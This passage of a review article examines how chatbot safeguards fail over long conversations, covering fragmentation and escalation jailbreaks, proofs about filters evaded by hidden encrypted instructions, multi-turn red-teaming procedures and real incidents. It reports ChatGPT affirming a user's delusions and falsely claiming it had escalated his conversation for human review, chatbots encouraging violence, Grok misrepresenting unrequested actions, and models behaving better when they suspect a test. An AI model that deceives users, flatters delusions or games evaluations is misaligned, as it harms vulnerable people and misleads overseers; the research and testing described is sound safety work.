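The survey example is a case of what the July 2026 paper calls aggregation leakage, in which separate harmless facts together reveal something private. A related problem is fragmentation, in which a user splits a forbidden request into acceptable parts. Suppose a university provides a tutoring chatbot that may explain and suggest but may not write assessed essays. A student asks for an outline, then for an example of a good opening, then for a clearer version of one paragraph, and so on. Any tutor might give this help once, but after twenty such turns the chatbot has written the essay.

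Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, turned this into a general argument against relying on filters. It has four premises:

1. A complex text consists of simpler parts and a structure that joins them.
2. A useful chatbot must be allowed to produce the parts, because harmless texts use them too.
3. The user can request each part in a separate conversation, so the filter never receives the parts together.
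4. The user knows the structure and can put the parts together.

If all four conditions hold, the user can obtain a forbidden text even though the filter correctly approves every output. Making the filter more accurate would not help, because it already judges each text correctly.

The argument depends heavily on what the user already knows. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a chatbot can output every letter of the alphabet, but a user could arrange those letters into a forbidden text only if they already knew the text. The argument matters when the parts contain something the user lacks and are easier to join than to produce. They say that people would have to assess this case by case, and they don't estimate how often it happens.

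The argument also depends on the requests being made in separate conversations. A filter that reads the whole transcript could detect the essay if the student requests every paragraph in one conversation, but not if the student opens a new conversation for each paragraph. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with measures such as monitoring users and controlling what they can access. Ordinary users seldom split up a request to hide it, so the argument hardly applies to them.

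### Gradual escalation

In escalation, each request goes slightly further than the one before. The July 2026 paper distinguishes two forms. In behavioural conditioning, the user's aim stays the same and the chatbot becomes more compliant, for example because the user keeps rephrasing a request and building on partial answers. In intent drift, the aim itself changes. Suppose a user planning a surprise party for a partner asks how shared calendars work, and then how location sharing works. Several turns later, the user mentions that the partner has moved out and wants no contact, then repeats the question about location sharing. The wording is the same, but the question is now about tracking someone who has left.

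Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Multi-Turn Toxic Behaviors in Open-Domain Chatbots*, tested escalation with an automated tester called ToxicChat. To make it, they trained DialoGPT, one of the chatbots from the 2021 tests, further on conversations assembled from online comments. ToxicChat then held five-turn conversations with other chatbots. Perspective API scored every message and reply, and any score above 0.5 counted as toxic.

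The target chatbot gave a toxic reply in 10 of 100 conversations when the team arranged the training comments at random, and in 42 when they arranged them from least to most toxic. However, the tester trained on the ordered comments also wrote more toxic messages, with an average toxicity score of 0.355 against 0.087, so much of the increase could come from more offensive messages rather than gradual escalation. A toxic reply followed a non-toxic message in 7 of 100 conversations with the random order and 13 of 100 with the toxicity order, a difference that could be due to chance.

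The strongest version of the tester drew toxic replies from three other chatbots in 34%, 65% and 67% of conversations. The rates for toxic replies to non-toxic messages were between 10% and 12%. When the team sent ordinary messages from a collection of friendly conversations, the rates were between 0% and 2%. These chatbots were far weaker than today's, so the percentages are of historical interest, but the gap between provoked and friendly conversations suggests that average results from ordinary chat reveal little about how a chatbot behaves when provoked.

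Chen and colleagues also collected 205 opening messages from conversations that later led to a toxic reply. When they sent each opener by itself, only 37 produced a toxic reply. The other 168, or 82%, would have passed a single-message test. The openers may not have caused the later failures, because the tester sent other messages afterward and each conversation gave the chatbot several chances to fail instead of one.

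Escalation can lead a chatbot to give a harmful reply that a filter still catches. When the team placed a safety filter on the replies, the toxic reply rate against their ordered tester fell from 60% to 10%, from 33% to 2% and from 41% to 9% for the three chatbots. Most of these conversations therefore ended with a reply that a filter could recognise without seeing the earlier messages. If the filter was Perspective API with a threshold of 0.5, they would not meet the July 2026 definition, because the last turn contained a reply that scored above the threshold.

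### The chatbot's own earlier replies

A chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it accepted a false premise or adopted a certain tone at turn 2, it is more likely to give a reply consistent with that at turn 8. Suppose a user jokes that their cat is a qualified tax adviser, and the chatbot plays along. Six turns later, the user asks a sincere question about a deduction, and the chatbot, still playing along, reports what the cat recommends.

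A user can deliberately insert misleading text into the conversation, such as a passage that resembles the developer's own policy. The July 2026 paper calls this context poisoning. Once the message containing the text passes the filter, the model continues to use that text in later turns.

Chen and colleagues give an example of earlier messages affecting a chatbot's reply. They sent DialoGPT five messages in five separate conversations, and none of the replies was toxic. When they sent the same five messages in a single conversation, the last reply scored 0.666 for toxicity, compared with 0.341 when the chatbot received the fifth message alone. DialoGPT chooses its words partly at random, so this difference could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier red-teaming of the language model Gopher, which found that a chatbot that had been offensive near the start of a conversation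 was more likely to be offensive again.

### Dependence and reinforced delusion

A conversation can also harm the user without conveying any forbidden information. Suppose a lonely person talks to a chatbot every evening. The chatbot says it enjoyed the conversation, and when the user mentions cancelling plans with friends, it says that a quiet night sounds restful. Each reply is kind and would be harmless to most people, but after two months of such replies, the user has stopped seeing anyone.

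Suppose a user has begun to think that songs on the radio contain messages for them. The chatbot calls this an interesting pattern, suggests keeping a list of the songs, and later helps sort the list by theme. The same replies would be acceptable for a music student, but here the chatbot is treating a delusion as a reasonable project and adding material to it. The next section describes real cases.

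None of the five types in the July 2026 paper fits these examples well. The definition can cover them only if the policy forbids encouraging dependence or delusion. If the policy lists only dangerous information and hateful language, y(S) is 0, and giving a filter more conversation history will not make it flag the conversation correctly.

The closest category in DiaSafety is "Risk Ignorance", which covers replies that overlook or worsen a user's distress. Annotators found it difficult to judge even in a single exchange. Their agreement was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the lowest of the three categories that people labelled. Sun and colleagues' classifiers labelled 43.9% of replies to messages from this category by medium-sized DialoGPT, a chatbot of the time, as ignoring a risk. Averaged over messages from all five categories, only 6.5% of its replies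 were offensive by themselves. The low agreement makes the 43.9% a rough figure, but offensive language was clearly not the chatbot's main problem.

Judging months of friendly conversation is presumably even harder. The harm may not begin at any particular turn, and the same conversation could be good for one person and bad for another. If the person starts a new conversation each evening, even a filter that checks each conversation in full covers only a small part of the history at a time.

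### What proofs about filters assume

Several papers prove that, under certain assumptions, no filter can catch everything, however good it is and however much text it is given.

Glukhov and colleagues' second argument concerns filters that check a chatbot's output. They assume that the chatbot can encode its reply when instructed, that an encoded forbidden text is also forbidden if the recipient can decode it, and that the filter has no information about which codes the recipient knows. Any permitted text might then be a forbidden text in code, so a consistent filter must either allow everything or block everything.

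The conclusion is extreme because the assumptions give the filter so little information. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the strict result does not cover a filter that reads the user's messages as well as the replies. The result also does not show that such a filter would make mistakes in ordinary use. Someone who asks for a soup recipe has not arranged a secret code with the chatbot, so a filter can judge the recipe by its plain meaning.

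Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied the limits that computing power places on a filter. Their main theorem concerns filters on the user's prompts and makes these assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the chatbot. If a trusted filter were equally powerful, the developer could use it instead of the chatbot.
- The filter must let harmless prompts through, and there are a great many different ones.
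- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can set quickly but that nobody else can solve without a fixed amount of computation, even with many computers working in parallel.

In the standard puzzle, the solver squares a number r t times in a row and finds the remainder after dividing the result by n, the product of two secret primes. Take r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77. Someone who does not know the factors has to square ten times, keeping only the remainder after each step: 4, 16, 25, 9 and so on, ending at 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can replace the full exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, with its remainder after division by 6 × 10 = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes and a large t, this shortcut saves an enormous amount of work.

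The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction using the answer to a puzzle, then substitutes the encrypted instruction and the puzzle for the random numbers that would normally select the words of a harmless prompt. The resulting prompt reads like any other. Ball and colleagues construct a chatbot that recovers the puzzle and the encrypted instruction from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the chatbot does not have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

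The theorem proves that such chatbots can exist, not that any chatbot in use behaves this way. Ball and colleagues concede that the one they construct "may exhibit contrived behavior", but say that weaknesses which looked artificial in theory have led to real attacks. Their example is the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in smart contracts, programs that run on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. This is a fair warning for anyone who filters a model they do not trust, but it has little bearing on a lonely user or a student with an essay, who would not hide encrypted instructions in their messages.

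Ball and colleagues' theorem about output filters is stronger in one respect, because it holds even when the filter has more computing power than the chatbot. But they construct both the chatbot and the standard of harm so that whether an output is harmful depends on the solution to a hidden puzzle. The theorem does not apply when a filter can easily tell whether a reply is harmful, as with an openly racist insult. The theorems do not depend on a conversation having several turns, but they are relevant here because they imply that giving a filter the whole transcript would not by itself guarantee safety.

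Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a chatbot could produce every possible text of any length, an error-free filter would exist only for policies where some algorithm can always decide whether a text is allowed. No algorithm can do this for a policy that forbids every program that would perform a harmful action, because it would have to predict what any program will do. Real chatbots have a maximum reply length, though, so the number of possible replies is finite. A perfect filter therefore exists in principle as a list of all the forbidden replies, although finding that list may be impractical.

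Amer and colleagues also show that the proof sets no minimum on a filter's average error rate. Some finite set of replies accounts for 99.9% of what the chatbot produces. A filter that allows only the permitted replies in that set will never pass a forbidden reply, and it will wrongly block at most 0.1% of the chatbot's output. Such a filter exists for any policy, even if nobody has a general method for building it.

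A low average error rate gives little protection against someone looking for gaps in the filter. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are with attackers, 50 of whom succeed, and the filter makes no other mistakes. Its error rate is only 0.005%, even though it failed to stop half of the attackers.

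## What have real long conversations shown about deployed safeguards?

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer, because the effects of the model's safety training can partly wear off. The first time a user mentions wanting to die, the chatbot might respond properly with a crisis line, yet much later in the same conversation it could send a reply that its safeguards should have prevented.

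This is a weakness in the chatbot's trained behaviour, but a classifier that checks one reply at a time works the same way at message 200 as at message 1. OpenAI reported a different problem with its classifiers, which sometimes underestimated how severe something was, so ChatGPT showed content the company had meant to block. It was adjusting the thresholds in response, and also researching how to take account of a warning sign from an earlier chat, since a user can express suicidal intent and then open a new conversation.

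OpenAI also conceded that ChatGPT might not recognise danger in a cheerful message. For example, if a user who had not slept for two nights said they were invincible and could drive around the clock, ChatGPT could reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity.

### OpenAI's later figures for long conversations

Two months later, OpenAI estimated that its latest models had "maintained over 95% reliability" in longer conversations. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that the test conversations were based on real situations and that OpenAI selected them because models were likely to fail on them. A score of 95% on such a set is encouraging, but OpenAI did not specify whether it scored single replies or whole conversations. If 95% of single replies were acceptable and lapses were independent, a conversation with 50 replies would have a 92% chance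 of at least one lapse (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

The standard behind these scores is also somewhat uncertain. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies in OpenAI's wider mental health tests, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for not describing in detail how it identified problematic exchanges, and for not committing to regular updates.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports results for long single conversations in which the risk became clear only gradually. Safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so these results don't show how often the responses were safe. A 50% improvement could mean going from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

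The same update lets ChatGPT take account of warning signs from earlier conversations. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about those signs, which ChatGPT can use in a later chat if a serious concern arises. In tests that ran across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences in everyday chats, so the added context doesn't seem to have made ChatGPT noticeably more cautious with other users. However, the work covers only self-harm and harm to others, and a user may show signs of neither while the chatbot is persuading him that he has made a historic discovery.

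### The Allan Brooks transcripts

Over nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT convinced a user named Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. It told him he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that signals from his future self showed he could not die. It also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and to contact the US National Security Agency. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, with Brooks's permission. Steven Adler was a safety researcher at OpenAI until January 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

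In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released a set of classifiers for studying users' emotional well-being. Adler later ran some of them on Brooks's conversations. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement". According to Futurism, they labelled more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique.

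Agreement is usually harmless, and no company would block a reply just for agreeing with the user. An agreement rate of 85% over many messages is more worrying, particularly when the user is claiming to be immortal. To judge how well these classifiers would detect harmful conversations, we would also need to know how often they flag agreement in long, harmless ones, because a chatbot helping someone plan a garden probably agrees with them most of the time too.

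When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally", and a few hours later it claimed to have submitted several critical flags for human review. Neither claim was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or find out whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation.

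Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological effects and offering the transcripts. After an automated exchange, the team explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. He wrote again to say he was reporting psychological harm, and received general advice about chatbots' factual errors. He wrote a third time, attaching files of excerpts, and again got no reply that engaged with the details.

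### Failing to detect and failing to act

Long conversations can go wrong because no safeguard recognises a harmful pattern, or because one does but no useful action follows. A better classifier would help only with the first problem.

Adler's classifier results are good evidence that OpenAI could have detected the pattern with tools it already had. They are sometimes taken as proof that OpenAI ignored its own warnings, but Adler ran the classifiers months after the conversations, and OpenAI had not committed to using them on live traffic. The support emails are stronger evidence of a failure to act. Brooks had recognised the harm and described it to the company in plain language, and the company sent him generic advice.

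Acting on every automatic flag would be difficult, though. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 involves a real emergency, and a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it flags 90 real emergencies and 9,999 harmless conversations. Fewer than 1 in 100 flags are correct, so a team that phoned someone after every flag would almost always be intruding needlessly. Repeated flags on one user are stronger evidence than a single flag, but they are not independent, because whatever caused one false flag may cause another.

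The lawsuit *Raine v. OpenAI* concerns what should happen after a safeguard flags content. Edwards (2025) reported in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* that Matt and Maria Raine sued after their 16-year-old son Adam, who had used ChatGPT extensively, died by suicide in April 2025. According to PolitiFact, Adam had begun using it regularly for homework in September 2024, and by March he was telling it that it was his only friend.

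The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the company did not intervene. In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI denied causing his death. It argued that he had misused the product and got around its protections, and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

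These two accounts are compatible on the main factual point. If the allegation is true, a classifier detected the danger many times. If OpenAI's reply is true, the chatbot also detected it and gave a referral each time. The disagreement would then be about whether referrals were enough, or whether a company that has recorded hundreds of flags on one teenager's conversations should do more. A logged flag does not prove that any employee saw it, but if a system records flags and sends them to nobody, better detection will not fix that problem.

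OpenAI said in August 2025 that it used human review for users who appeared to be planning to harm others. For self-harm, it described supportive replies, referrals and the blocking of unsafe outputs, and said it did not report these cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced parental controls and a plan to route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Routing responds to a detection without involving another person, so a false alarm does the user little harm.

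### Chat logs from people who reported harm

Brooks's experience resembles those of other people who reported delusions after using chatbots. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 users. Among the conversations with an identifiable model, most were with GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, and some were with GPT-5.

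Some participants responded to a survey, open from September 2025 to January 2026, for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Journalists referred some, and Brooks helped put the researchers in touch with participants. Moore and colleagues then excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to process, or showed no sign of delusions.

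The researchers developed 28 labels for user and chatbot behaviors and had a Gemini model apply them to each message, using the three preceding messages as context. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied they were sentient in 21.2%. One participant started by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a conscious version of one of the characters.

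Conversations continued more than twice as long, on average, after messages in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Romantic talk may have kept people chatting, or people who were already deeply involved may have talked more romantically. Moore and colleagues treat the result as a correlation. They suggest that safeguards against such talk may weaken over many turns, which would fit OpenAI's own account, but they cannot establish this from their data.

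The researchers manually checked every message that the Gemini model had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, then examined the chatbots' responses. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each type of response occurred. A chatbot could respond in more than one of these ways.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts (69 messages) | After violent thoughts (82 messages) |
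|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2 | 59.6 |
| Discouraged harm or, for suicidal thoughts, gave sources of help | 56.4 | 16.7 |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9 | 33.3 |

The paper gives the last figure as 17% in one passage and a third elsewhere. Even 17% is alarming, because the users had expressed their violent thoughts openly and a filter would have needed little context to recognise them.

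The manual check also gives a rough idea of how well a language model detects such messages. Of 81 messages that the Gemini model labelled as suicidal, the researchers confirmed 69. Of 133 that it labelled as violent, they confirmed only 82, so 38% were false alarms, even after several rounds of revising the instructions. One difficulty was distinguishing role-play from sincere statements. The share of false alarms would presumably be higher in ordinary traffic, where violent thoughts are much rarer.

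The 19 participants' histories were also spread over 4,761 separate conversations, an average of about 250 each. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but a few very long ones raised the average to 82. Some participants carried the relationship from one conversation to the next themselves. One had the chatbot write a description of its personality, then pasted it into new conversations to restore that personality. Each new conversation could therefore start with the delusion already in place.

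### Four covert tests by the US government

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, examined what happens when users deliberately try to get past the safeguards. Its *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a bomb attack and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. It ran one test on each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), and did not disclose which platform produced which result.

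The investigators posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they began with prewritten prompts from standards bodies and academic studies, which failed to get harmful information from any of the four platforms. They then improvised, basing each message on the last reply. Each chatbot took less than 12 hours to produce information that GAO considered sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. A static test set of the opening prompts would have given every platform a perfect score. But improvising also gave the investigators many more attempts, so the tests can't be used to determine how much the conversation itself contributed.

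GAO reports that its prompts also triggered safeguards on every platform, leading to refusals, removed content or suspended accounts. But the response mostly applied to one message, and the investigators could try again with the next. Brinsa writes that one company suspended the undercover account after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the following day, when the investigators already had the information. GAO could not tell whether the safeguards or an error caused the deletions.

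OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three fell short of its current policy. The investigators still got the information they wanted. Brinsa takes OpenAI's finding as a sign of the gap between grading responses one at a time and reading the whole conversation. That may be right, but the three responses might have contained most of the dangerous information, in which case a better single-message filter could have stopped the test.

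Some real attackers split a malicious task across several sessions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* reports that the security group Cisco Talos found this practice in prompt logs recovered from criminals' computers.

GAO cautioned that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its staff checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, but safety and time constraints kept them from verifying every step, and they did not build a device or attack anything. GAO also noted that the information was not new. The chatbots helped by combining it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. All four companies told GAO that they had since improved their safeguards, so the results describe the products as they were in spring 2026.

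### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

GAO succeeded in all four of its tests. If each test had had less than a 47% chance of success, four successes in a row would have happened less than 5% of the time, so persistent testers of this kind probably had a reasonably good chance of succeeding. This calculation treats the four platforms as equally easy to defeat, which they may not be. It also does not measure how many users try, or how many of them would keep going for hours after a refusal.

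The 19 chat logs are even less suitable for estimating frequency. Every log contained signs of delusions because Moore and colleagues had excluded those that did not. Their results could fit a harm that affects one regular user in a thousand or one in a million. They also had no comparison group of people who chatted as much without coming to harm, so the high rate of flattery might be typical of long conversations. People who died, who never realised what had happened, or who were too embarrassed to share their messages are probably underrepresented.

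Brooks's case is known because he spoke to journalists, and Raine's because his parents went to court. Such cases can show that a particular failure is possible and, with full transcripts, roughly how it developed. Estimating how often it happens requires a sample of ordinary conversations, including uneventful ones, which the companies hold. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised records of harmful incidents with independent researchers, along with borderline cases in which a conversation looked worrying but nobody reported harm. The borderline cases would help researchers work out which warning signs predict harm and how many people a safeguard would interrupt unnecessarily by acting on them.

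## How do testers probe a chatbot as an adversary over many turns?

GAO's investigators failed with prewritten prompts but succeeded once they improvised. Researchers have turned this kind of improvisation into a repeatable procedure. The tester chooses a goal, sends a message, judges the reply, and then continues, retries, restarts or stops.

### The test as a loop

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, divide the procedure into five parts, so that a researcher can replace one and keep the other four. Their subject is jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do something it should refuse. The tester can send messages and read replies, but has no access to the model's weights, hidden instructions or safety classifiers. The five parts are:

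- a strategy, π, which is the general plan for the conversation
- message generation, G, which writes the next message
- a judge, E, which scores the reply
- flow control, C, which decides what to do next
- refinement, U, which rewrites a message that did not work

Let x be the goal, M the target model and Hₜ₋₁ the conversation before turn t. Each turn then has four steps:

1. Message generation uses the strategy, the goal, the conversation so far and the earlier scores to write a message: qₜ = G(π, x, Hₜ₋₁, e₁…eₜ₋₁).
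2. The target model replies: rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁).
3. The judge scores the reply against the goal: eₜ = E(rₜ, x).
4. Flow control picks an action: aₜ = C(Hₜ, eₜ).

The tester can advance to the next turn, retry this one, restart from an earlier point, or stop. To retry, the tester refines the old message qₜ using its score eₜ and sends the new message, U(qₜ, eₜ), instead.

Suppose the goal is to get a chatbot to abandon the correct answer that 91 is not prime (7 × 13 = 91). The judge gives 1 if the chatbot keeps to the right answer, 3 if it wavers, and 5 if it says that 91 is prime. The budget allows two conversations of up to three turns, with one retry in each. The strategy is to express polite doubt in the first conversation and flatly contradict the chatbot in the second.

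| Conversation and turn | Tester's message | Chatbot's reply | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, turn 1 | Asks whether 91 is prime | No, it is 7 × 13 | 1 | Advance |
| 1, turn 2 | Wonders whether that is right | Yes, it is right | 1 | Retry |
| 1, turn 2 again | Wonders in different words | There may be a mistake | 3 | Advance |
| 1, turn 3 | Asks for a final answer | 91 is not prime | 1 | Restart |
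| 2, turn 1 | Asks whether 91 is prime | No, it is 7 × 13 | 1 | Advance |
| 2, turn 2 | Says that 91 is prime | Apologises and agrees | 5 | Stop |

A retry replaces the failed message, so the failed attempt is no longer in the conversation when the chatbot wavers. The middle score is useful here too, because a judge limited to yes or no would have scored both attempts at turn 2 the same, leaving flow control no basis for building on the rewritten message.

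The tester reached the goal, so it counts as a full success in the attack success rate, even though the chatbot gave the wrong answer in only one of six replies. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the budget or the judge can substantially change how published methods rank, so a success rate means little unless the budget and judge are also reported.

### Crowdworkers and the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection

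Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) at Facebook used crowdworkers for this kind of test in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. They asked the workers to make the chatbot say something offensive, because hostile users try to do that once a bot is public. In earlier work, crowdworkers had tested a safety classifier by writing offensive messages that it would wrongly pass.

The crowdworkers had to chat naturally while trying to provoke an unsafe reply. They marked each of the bot's replies as safe or unsafe and estimated what share of the population would object to the unsafe ones. Three other people later checked the labels. Each conversation was planned to run for seven exchanges, each a human message followed by a bot reply. The paper counts every message as a turn, for a total of 14.

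The resulting collection, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and a third of those came from the bots, so roughly a quarter of the bots' replies were offensive. In more than 42% of the conversations, the crowdworker sent at least three unsafe messages or inappropriate probing questions. A filter on the user's messages would often have found something to flag, so these conversations are mostly poor examples of conversation-level harm. However, much of the offensive language contained no profanity, and a list of swear words would have missed it.

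Xu and colleagues then trained a classifier on the collection to judge each message in its context. When it filtered the user's messages and the bot's drafts, the bot was safer than with existing classifiers. The team also tried to make the filter unnecessary. They used a safety classifier to find training examples that called for a safer reply, then trained the chatbot to give one. The retrained chatbot was safer than the other chatbots in the comparison and remained as engaging.

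A red-team test can therefore supply training data for a filter. But the new filter was still static, and it had learned from the attacks these crowdworkers happened to try.

### Scale AI's expert testers in 2024

By 2024, several methods of training models to refuse had reduced the success rate of automated attacks to almost zero. Most of those attacks used a single message. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues tested whether these methods also worked against attacks spread over a conversation. They used experienced testers working for Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and testing to AI developers.

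The team took 240 forbidden goals from HarmBench, a public collection for testing models, and tried them against four defences applied to a small version of Meta's Llama 3. The testers used a chat window and had no access to the model's internals. For each goal, the procedure was as follows:

1. One tester had up to 30 minutes to succeed.
2. If that attempt succeeded only in part, another tester started again from scratch.
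3. A reviewer checked any apparent success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third tester tried, and another reviewer checked the result.
4. OpenAI's GPT-4o made a final check of the successes that the reviewers had approved.

The table gives the percentage of goals achieved. The middle column counts a goal if any of six automated attacks achieved it.

| Defence | Human testers | Any of six automated attacks | Best single automated attack |
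|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7 | 8.3 | 5.4 |
| LAT | 75.4 | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| DERTA | 87.9 | 68.3 | 35.0 |
| Cygnet | 70.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

According to the paper's abstract, people succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that reported single-digit success rates for automated attacks. This fairly describes LAT, but people succeeded only about half the time against RR, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks. The 0% figures for Cygnet come from its developers' paper, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human result.

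Even so, the gap is large, and the human testers had less access than two of the six automated attacks, which used the model's weights. The testers could, however, restart, rephrase and adjust how randomly the model chose its words, and up to three worked on one goal. The study shows that skilled people could defeat these defences in conversation, but it cannot separate the effect of conversation from those of skill and extra attempts.

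It also does not measure what a filter would have caught, because Li and colleagues tested only defences inside the model, with no guard models or other external checks.

A successful attempt took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. The team published 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 user messages, or just over five per conversation. These figures are now mostly of historical interest because the target was a small model from 2024. The more lasting result is that automated attacks produced the wrong ranking of the defences, succeeding more often against RR than against Cygnet when the reverse was true for people.

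Li and colleagues also tested unlearning, a method that tries to delete dangerous knowledge from a model instead of training the model to withhold it. The testers recovered answers to 51.2% of 43 biosecurity questions, compared with 25.6% for the six automated attacks combined. Much of the knowledge that the method was supposed to delete was therefore still in the model. This work was harder because the testers had no technical background in biosecurity, so the team dropped the 30-minute limit and stopped after 240 hours in total.

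### Scripted and adaptive tests

Expert testers are expensive, so most large tests are automated. The cheapest kind uses a fixed script of messages. Scripts are easy to repeat, and any difference in the results comes from the models or from chance, not from the tester. But a script can stop making sense partway through a conversation. For example, the third message might thank the chatbot for agreeing that 91 is prime when it has just refused to agree.

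A script can also stop before the last reply, so that the model under test completes a fixed conversation. This suits cases in which danger becomes apparent only gradually. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests with conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals a harmful intent. (A system card is a developer's published report on how it tested a model.)

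Fixed tests collected from earlier models' failures can also favor newer models. OpenAI had attacker models write prompts designed to defeat its GPT models, then gave the same prompts to Astra and two older generations of models. The older models refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI says was to be expected because the prompts were meant to defeat earlier models. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each test from an attacker that had not supplied any training data.

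In adaptive tests, another language model writes the messages. Some testers plan the whole sequence before the conversation starts and react only by rewording a message that fails. Others write each message after reading the last reply. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt five published methods from five parts. Three of the methods planned ahead, and two wrote as they went. Three of the five used a fixed strategy, and the other two generated new strategies for each goal.

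### Petri's auditing agents

Anthropic's Petri, an open-source tool released in October 2025, gives a language model more freedom in how it tests another. A human tester writes a seed instruction, a short description of the kind of situation to create. An auditor model then invents the details, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools the target model tries to use. It can also roll the conversation back and try something else. A separate judge model scores the finished transcripts.

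The seed supplies the loop's goal and part of its strategy, while the auditor handles message generation, refinement and flow control. The goals are broader than in most jailbreak tests. Some seeds involve a user who wants help with something harmful. Others put the model in a situation where it might deceive the user or take drastic action that nobody requested, so an audit can also find failures that no adversary was trying to cause.

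Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports tests in which two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran 181 seeds once on every target model, producing 362 transcripts per model. Three judges from three companies then scored each transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. xAI's Grok 4 deceived users more often than the other models, typically by taking an action nobody had requested and then misrepresenting it when asked.

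These scores are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often a model misbehaves in use. Anthropic notes that the absolute numbers depend on how many seeds give the model a chance to misbehave in a particular way, and that this count is largely arbitrary.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave better than usual. To reduce this, Anthropic rewrote its seeds and added a classifier that sends the auditor's implausible messages back for rewriting before the target receives them. On Claude models, the two measures together reduced the rate at which models said they were being tested by a median of 47.3%. Anthropic could count only the cases in which a model stated its suspicion. The changes also led some target models to overlook the opportunities for misbehaviour that the auditor had planted, so a lower misbehaviour score could simply mean that a model had not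 noticed them.

### Petri audits and system-card refusal scores

Audits and fixed tests can give very different impressions of the same model. According to its system card, Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious coding requests in a fixed test. In early 2026, Petri audited the same model against rules from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In one audit, Opus 4.5 wrote roughly 600 lines of working attack code for industrial control systems.

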